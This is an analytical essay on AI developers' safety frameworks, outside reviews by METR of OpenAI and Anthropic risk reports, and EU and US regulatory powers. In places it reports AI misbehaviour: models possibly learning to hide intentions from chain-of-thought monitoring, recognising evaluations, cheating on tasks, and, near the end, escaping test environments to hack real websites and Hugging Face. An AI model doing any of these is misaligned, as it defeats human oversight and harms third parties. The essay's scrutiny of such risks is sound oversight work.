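OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. A one in ten chance each year and a one in ten million chance would both fit the definition, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

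OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and comparing the two shows the difference between a precise commitment and a vague one. OpenAI's threshold applies when a generation of improvement, such as from its o1 model to its o3 model, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. If that improvement took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but some possible measurements would clearly show that OpenAI had crossed the threshold.

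Google DeepMind's threshold is AI that is "substantially accelerating" progress from "historical rates". If research doubled in speed, two readers could disagree about whether this was substantial without either misreading the text. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the company removed it.

A precise threshold can still be far too high. To show that it is not, a company has to explain why the safeguards it adds at that threshold would keep the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50 per cent, because it gave some reasons for matching particular security levels to particular capabilities. Half of the companies scored 10 per cent or less. No company showed in advance that it had set its thresholds correctly.

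The study cannot fill this gap, because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. Amazon, for instance, earned the highest score, 74 per cent, for protecting its models from theft, largely because it spent nearly three pages on its security and named specific encryption standards. That is useful, but a reader would still need to know whether those measures would stop the most capable thieves.

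### Is it fair to use standards from aviation and nuclear power?

Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI companies have to write about capabilities that do not exist yet, and no company could truthfully describe a proven method for controlling a much more capable model. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and call their benchmark aspirational.

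The combined scores help to show which gaps companies could already close. A company that copied every rival's best commitment would reach only 39 per cent on risk analysis, which suggests that parts of the method are still missing. On governance, it would reach 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20 per cent. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees on risk, and an AI company could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough. Yet nine of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

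The combined score may still make improvement look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues class as leaders in capability. Companies with less capable models can more easily promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, since they may not expect to reach it soon. SaferAI had also helped one of these companies, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The study discloses this, but advice from the people who design the test is likely to help a company score well.

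We can't tell from a score of 18 per cent how far AI lags behind the older industries, because nobody graded a reactor's safety case against the same 65 criteria. Established industries have also produced very poor documents, such as BP's spill plan and the Nimrod's safety case. A fairer comparison would put the best and worst documents from each field through the same blind grading.

The low scores cannot show that the frameworks were weak because there was no regulator. None of the 12 companies needed anyone's approval for its framework, yet the highest score was four times the lowest. Differences in money, staff and management must explain at least part of that spread.

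It is reasonable to expect candour from a young field, even if not solutions. Cohere's framework excluded the risk of models copying themselves because, Cohere said, research on such risks was immature and often lacked a clear account of how harm would occur. Critics can dispute those reasons, but most companies gave none for the risks they left out.

### A year of grades and revisions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. Its experts grade what companies do as well as what they write, including their testing, current harms and public lobbying. The three highest-scoring companies in the 2026 edition all did slightly better than in the summer 2025 edition.

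| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |

None of these gains is as large as the step from a C to a C+. The panel also changed between the two editions, and each final score in 2026 is an average of seven panelists' grades. If one new member graded a company a full letter higher than a predecessor would have, that alone would raise its score by about 0.14. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 37, and two recent additions, on serious incidents and military use, may make a company look worse even if it hasn't changed. Whether a company appears to have improved also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's score was higher than in summer 2025, but its grade had fallen from C+ to C since the winter edition.

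Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An average over dozens of indicators can rise while a company withdraws the commitment that would matter most in an emergency.

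Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found the same tendency in smaller details. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations. By August, xAI had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "we may notify". The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds.

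Google DeepMind's third version no longer named the three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". In the second version, the company said it would update its safety cases through further adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the third, it said only that it might do so if monitoring made this necessary.

These changes do not prove that either company became less careful. Either may have simplified its public text while improving its internal procedures, or found that its first version was badly designed. But neither gave a clear justification, so readers cannot tell what happened. Anthropic did better when it dropped its own unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, because it published a long explanation that critics could examine, though the new commitment was still weaker. Anthropic's score of 34 per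 cent is for the version before this change.

### Do companies keep their promises?

A framework can also fail because the company ignores it. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Six companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework still had not done so when Stelling and colleagues wrote. One of them, the French developer Mistral, came last in the 2026 index, with a score of 0.33.

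In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the US government. The companies averaged little more than half of the available marks, and 11 of them scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise secretly. Keeping some security measures secret is sensible, but it makes the promise impossible to check.

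Disclosure has not improved steadily either. The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much companies reveal about their models, was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions if it chooses to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that most companies' efforts to manage risk are still voluntary and that there is little evidence of how well they work in practice.

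Outsiders who cannot see a company's internal records depend partly on people who can. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with what went on inside the company, but a general criticism of the culture does not identify an error in any particular report. OpenAI's reply is just as hard to assess without knowing which releases it delayed and why.

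### The case for keeping the documents voluntary

Companies may write more candidly when what they write can't be used against them. California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so the developer's lawyers will want to write "may" instead of "will" wherever possible. A company that faces no penalty can set an ambitious target and admit when it misses, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it reported flaws in its own evaluations.

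This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The frameworks' most common faults are vague wording and missing numbers, which legal exposure would be expected to produce, but the companies wrote most of these texts before such penalties applied. They may have been preparing for the new laws, or they may have wanted commercial flexibility. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the prospect of legal scrutiny seems to have led companies to add material. But these frameworks sometimes still lacked the numerical thresholds and truly independent audits needed to check them.

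Companies can also revise voluntary documents quickly. A company can change a threshold as soon as it learns that a test is useless, whereas EDF and AREVA spent years agreeing changes to the UK EPR with British regulators. Stelling and colleagues think that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but is more worrying in one that outsiders are supposed to enforce. But the vehicle developers were free to update their self-assessments at any time, and almost none did. Quick revision can also remove good ideas. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated team effort to look for new kinds of risk, which the later version left out. A public list of changes with a reason for each would let companies learn quickly without hiding what they had dropped.

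The third argument is that companies will compete to publish better documents. Public rankings give them a reason to, because employees, customers and investors may prefer a company with a good reputation for safety. A good commitment by one company also makes it harder for others to claim the same thing is impossible. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, although the ranking covers much more than that document.

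Rivalry can also push standards down. Under the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised that in this case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have provisions that measure risk against what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends this approach, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if each company may lower its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can lead the rest to lower theirs without breaking their commitments.

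If companies competed strongly on quality, the easiest improvements should have spread first. A company can easily appoint a risk officer or promise not to censor outside evaluators, yet most have not appointed one and none has made that promise. Perhaps few readers care enough about such details to take their business elsewhere. A voluntary document matters more when its reader can grant or refuse something the company wants. For example, NHTSA notes that some American states may consult the self-assessments when they decide whether to let a company test its vehicles on their roads.

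## What has outside review changed in AI developers' safety reports?

METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed safety arguments for OpenAI and Anthropic at their invitation and published its objections. It has sometimes reviewed the same argument before and after the developer revised it, so outsiders can see which objections led to changes.

### Fourteen days to improve an experiment

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. A malicious user might retrain it to help with biological weapons or hacking, so OpenAI tried this first to see whether the retrained model would reach "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it called urgent.

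OpenAI limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either bring out the model's dangerous abilities more fully or add a test. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not beaten the expert baseline, so a model's rating might depend on it. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested all the models. It also added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the retraining data so that the model could practise the skill the test measured.

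METR also asked how often the model refused to answer. A model that refuses a dangerous question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, but a malicious user may be able to train the refusals away. OpenAI published results for a version it had trained not to refuse.

OpenAI made these changes to the experiments themselves, so the changes could have altered its conclusion. Other outside reviewers also gave advice, so METR may not deserve all the credit.

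OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, five of the six urgent ones and three of the other 11, probably because it considered one of the urgent ones only partly met. OpenAI adopted five of the seven proposals for bringing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests. The deadline may explain this, since adjusting an experiment usually takes less time than building a new one.

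OpenAI did not fully meet one urgent recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for rating a model "High". It replied that it used "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

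Even a reader who knows every test score therefore can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to rate the model "High". Setting thresholds in advance should stop a company from moving them after it sees the results, but if the company keeps the thresholds secret, outsiders can't check whether it moved them.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, covered several threats, including the danger that AI could take over scientific research and make it move too fast to control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument about that threat, which went roughly as follows:

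1. The model Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

For the first step, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models already scored too well on most of its automated tests for it to keep relying on them. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

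An employee who saw a 1 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 45 per cent chance. Even if all 16 had ticked it, their answers would not have supported the conclusion that the risk is very low, because the chance could have been anywhere from zero to almost half. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

Three of the 16 participants first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The report then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

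Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic may be right that this person "was clearly answering something different", but a missing answer is not a "no". METR's more accurate wording was that one participant had not answered directly and the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent.

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. If four employees had misread the question, and two had answered too high and two too low, Anthropic would have corrected only the high answers. People may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

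Anthropic also worded the survey in a way that hinted at the answer it expected. It told employees that their replies would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing and the sample size minor problems, although even 16 clear answers of "no" from a random sample would be compatible with about 17 per cent of staff disagreeing. METR was more worried that employees might be bad at judging such questions, because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

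Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger that Anthropic was worried about. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to study, AI research would not be fully automated, but it could still speed up enormously.

Anthropic also gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI's performance with that of human experts in different sciences. METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate biology or cybersecurity itself.

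### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". METR based its own conclusion on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

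This document reaches a plausible conclusion without supporting it. The months of public use also came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model. A lack of public reports is weaker evidence about research inside AI companies, because they have commercial reasons to keep their progress secret.

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In a post introducing them, METR (2026) recommends reading the original.

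METR dropped only two objections in the updated version, because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. It kept its objections about the answer scale, the employees' judgement, partial automation and other fields of research.

Anthropic could correct the count by rewriting a sentence. It would have had to survey its staff again to fix the answer scale, and make a different argument to deal with partial automation. METR was describing expected changes, so the comparison shows what Anthropic seemed willing to correct, which may differ from what it published.

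### Objections to the sabotage reports

Anthropic has also written reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed one on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025, and another on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times but disputed parts of the argument.

The 2025 review produced a more important correction than the one about the missing survey answer. Anthropic's argument depended partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Overseers may be able to read a model's harmful plans there, but if training penalises the model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them.

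METR asked Anthropic how much of this pressure the models had received, and Anthropic first indicated that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount might not have been negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This finding weakened Anthropic's safety argument, and Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

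METR also objected to irrelevant evidence. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly on the grounds that users could trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be highly capable.

The most persistent objection concerned evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic had placed its models in invented situations and looked for dangerous behaviour. If a model can tell that a situation is invented, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. METR raised this problem in 2025 and again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic answered that it generated new scenarios for each round of testing, but METR expected models to recognise these as artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often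 the model noticed a test and how its behaviour then changed.

METR also listed minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, some of which Anthropic had missed in its assessment. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Such cheating is far from sabotage, but if Anthropic missed minor misbehaviour, it might also have missed something more serious.

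Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing a draft of METR's review. In the first version, Anthropic assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful actions. METR pointed out that a model could also acquire such goals earlier, while learning from text. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and changed its rating of the reasoning behind that claim to sufficient. Its ratings of the other 14 claims did not change.

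Anthropic left one objection unanswered that it could have resolved by adding a single sentence. The 2025 report had listed the conditions under which its conclusions would hold for future models, including that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale. The 2026 report left this condition out, and METR wanted it back because a Claude model might have more opportunity for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. The revised version still did not include it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the difficulty of the work can't explain every objection it left unanswered.

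### Counting the objections

METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates meaningful doubt about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to affect that conclusion. The table shows the number of objections before and after Anthropic's revisions.

| Argument | Significant, before | Significant, after | Minor, before | Minor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
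| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 (expected) | 4 | 3 (expected) |

The number of significant objections fell by about a third, from 19 to 13. Anthropic resolved somewhat more than six, because METR's final list for the 2025 report includes some objections that were not on the earlier one. Anthropic says in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it edited the text in response to the reviews.

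These figures measure improvement only roughly, because METR knew which version it was reading and could have split one objection into two or merged two into one.

METR's labels also depend on whether the conclusion seems true. It called none of its objections "critical", the label for a flaw that would make it reject the main conclusion. But METR wrote that without outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information about automated research. If the answers had been unsatisfactory, it would have called some of its objections critical. METR may therefore call an objection "significant" even when the argument is very weak, because it believes the conclusion for other reasons.

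### Answers that only METR could see

METR dropped or softened some objections because Anthropic answered them privately. For instance, the 2026 sabotage report noted that Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with safety research, and METR wanted to know why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained, but the explanation did not appear in the report.

METR also asked whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew that objection too. METR downgraded another objection from significant to minor after Anthropic described how it had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but Anthropic had also done a basic human check of those tasks.

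There was only one case in which METR dropped an objection because Anthropic added information from a private answer to its report. Anthropic had called one test's results unreliable without saying how the model performed. It told METR that the model had performed poorly, then added more information to the revised report.

Private answers can reassure METR without strengthening the public argument, so readers have to trust that METR asked the right questions and understood the replies. Private answers can also reveal new problems. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse at sabotage than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

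Access also took time to produce results. In its March review, METR wrote that all five employees who had given worrying survey answers later changed them. It learned only while working on the review it finished in April that one of the five had never directly answered.

Outsiders can still find some weaknesses using only public evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that this later model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the claim was probably true, but noted that it rested largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one biology task had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the test may have understated the model's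 ability. They could not tell whether unpublished evidence would have settled either point.

### The developer's control over the review

Both OpenAI and Anthropic required METR to sign confidentiality agreements and checked its reviews before publication. METR said that these checks did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published version of the company's research paper and a draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss the missing criteria for a "High" rating. Because of the agreement, readers cannot see some of the before-and-after evidence about the most important recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

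For the 2025 sabotage review, METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. METR described this as part of a pilot and wants future checks to cover only confidential information.

We can read only the reviews that developers have allowed METR to publish, so the table could be missing harsher objections. Anthropic let METR announce that each 2026 review was under way. If no review had followed, readers could have inferred that the findings were unfavorable, much as Milgrom's buyer infers bad news from a salesman's silence.

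METR also had little ability to check what Anthropic told it. In 2025 it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with Anthropic's. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith and that a developer could have gamed the review.

Anthropic's policy says that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Even a financially independent reviewer needs these companies' cooperation to see private evidence, which gives it a reason to be tactful. METR still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

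Timing limited the effect of the reviews on Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the next day, when the model was already on sale. METR began reviewing the section on automated research on 6 March and delivered its reviews 52 days later. By contrast, OpenAI received METR's advice on gpt-oss early enough to change its experiments before releasing the model.

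The comparison involves two companies and different kinds of review, but it fits the psychological evidence that people respond better to scrutiny before they have committed themselves. OpenAI's 14-day limit shows that even an early review can leave too little time for major new tests.

### The August 2026 report

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside review in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both report that the Trust did not use this power for the August 2026 report. There is no public sign of a review like METR's either. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 mention that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, assessed a "recent" Anthropic risk report, but do not say which one.

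Anthropic included a review written by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic might improve the behaviour it measures without making its models safer in general. A developer may learn something useful from such a review, but it isn't an outside review, because the reviewer is the developer's own product.

Anthropic had recently narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report said that Anthropic's models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. An outside reviewer could have asked whether the new threshold was better or merely easier to stay below.

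The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Mowshowitz pointed to a failure of monitoring. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic do more to find and record incidents. In March 2026 it recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring and expand it from 10 per cent of the use of its coding tool to nearly all. These measures might not have caught the problem, but METR had identified a weakness in arguments that relied on Anthropic not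 having found anything alarming.

The August argument was more explicit in some ways. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026) describes a formal model of misalignment risk, though the arguments about automated research and weapons were less formal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that many of its claims would fail if models had strong hidden abilities. In 2025, METR had asked Anthropic to identify the evidence its conclusion depended on most. Anthropic may have followed this advice, or it may have needed a more careful argument as its models became more capable.

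### When the reviewer builds the argument

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the danger that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that develop them. METR wrote this assessment itself rather than checking a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR (2026) tested the companies' internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examined unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled them. It considered separately what harm the agents could do, why they might try to do it and whether they would have the opportunity. A reviewer that chooses the questions can look for a danger that the developer's argument leaves out, such as partial automation, which Anthropic's argument did not cover.

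METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, nearly 22 times as many as in Anthropic's survey. The larger sample reduces the effect of a few unusual answers, but respondents could still misjudge how much AI helps them.

The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out no confidential information important to its conclusions. Readers cannot inspect the withheld information, but they know whether METR thought it mattered.

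This arrangement can produce a better public assessment without improving the developers' own arguments. METR also gave each company a private report, which may have led some companies to change their reasoning or safeguards. To find out, outsiders would need to compare each company's internal assessments from before and after it received its report.

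## Can AI regulators supply the scrutiny that worked in other industries?

METR saw private evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies agreed to show it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand such evidence. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from those for high-risk systems.

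### What the EU AI Office can demand

The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains.

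Most of these developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the rules. Signatories must write a frontier safety framework and give it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model in the EU, they normally also submit a risk report for that model, called a Model Report. In it, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion.

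Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Both must still obey the Act, but they must show their compliance in other ways.

If a developer's documents do not satisfy the AI Office, it can go further. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the steps:

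1. The office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

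But a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so it can benefit from delay. When Oklo failed to explain the worst accident its reactor could have, it could not build the reactor. An AI developer that gives vague answers can keep selling its model until the office decides to act.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient.

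The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In Nemko Digital's slightly different account, the large group received questions about copyright, and only selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety.

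The safety questions covered model theft, monitoring after release, the access developers give outside evaluators, and how developers respond to the evaluators' recommendations. METR could report that Anthropic had not answered some of METR's objections, but it could not make the company explain why. The AI Office can require an explanation, although it doesn't have to publish it.

### What American regulators can demand

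California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

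The state can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it cannot reject a safety argument just because its evidence is too weak. For example, a company that surveys its staff about a model's abilities may be breaking the law if it misreports how many answered "no". It is not breaking the law if it accurately reports a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50 per cent" and then concludes that the risk is tiny, even though the survey is weak evidence for that conclusion.

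The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The bill legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, which was the provision closest to giving a regulator the power to reject a developer's safety argument.

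Congress has not given any federal agency the power to block the release of a frontier model. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, Quartz reports, but states have largely ignored the proposal and kept legislating. The White House later considered requiring government testing and approval before release. Kevin Hassett, an adviser to the president, said models would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. In August, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentioned a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that by November the federal centre for AI safety had no leader and was moving closer to the White House.

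### How these powers compare with older ones

The table compares the AI regulators with the drug and nuclear reviewers whose work led applicants to change their evidence or designs.

| | FDA (drugs) | NRC (reactors) | EU AI Office | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Before sale | Before construction or operation | None before release, but can order withdrawal | None |
| Expert staff | Specialists who reanalyse trial data | Technical staff and an expert advisory committee | About 40 in its safety unit | Small or still forming |
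| Access to raw evidence | Trial plans and full results | Calculations and test records | Can demand documents, the model and source code | Mostly summaries and incident reports |
| Independence | Government agency | Government agency, with a committee independent of its staff | Part of the Commission, which also promotes European industry | State agencies |
| Settled criteria | Fairly clear for effectiveness, less so for harm | Detailed rules and numerical benchmarks | Developers largely set their own | Developers set their own |
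| Published objections | Review reports and, since 2025, refusal letters | Questions, evaluations and some dissents | Has not named the companies it questioned | Incident summaries, not objections to arguments |

The AI Office comes closest to the older regulators in its access to evidence. It also has a strong formal power to withdraw a model, but this is harder to use than the power to refuse approval, because withdrawing a popular model means answering to every business that has started using it as well as to the developer.

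### Forty people

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a similar count of 36 in July, and a Commission official told Soares that it was 38. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it was over 40 and that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

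The NRC's first NuScale review took more than 250,000 hours. If the AI safety unit's 40 members each work 1,700 hours a year, they would need almost four years to spend that many hours on one model. The FAA had 47 people in its office for overseeing Boeing alone.

The AI Office has 38 people in its safety unit and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. That is 72 in total, but the German MEP Axel Voss had argued that the two units needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all the new posts went to these two units, the total would be only 110.

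But a good review does not always need a large staff. METR took 52 days to show that Anthropic's survey could not support its conclusion, and anyone could have questioned the walruses in BP's plan. Forty capable people could find many faults of this kind if they concentrated on the few companies with the most advanced models, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommended to Soares. They would have more trouble finding a fault like NuScale's missing boron analysis, which the NRC's much larger staff overlooked.

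### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where programmers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models.

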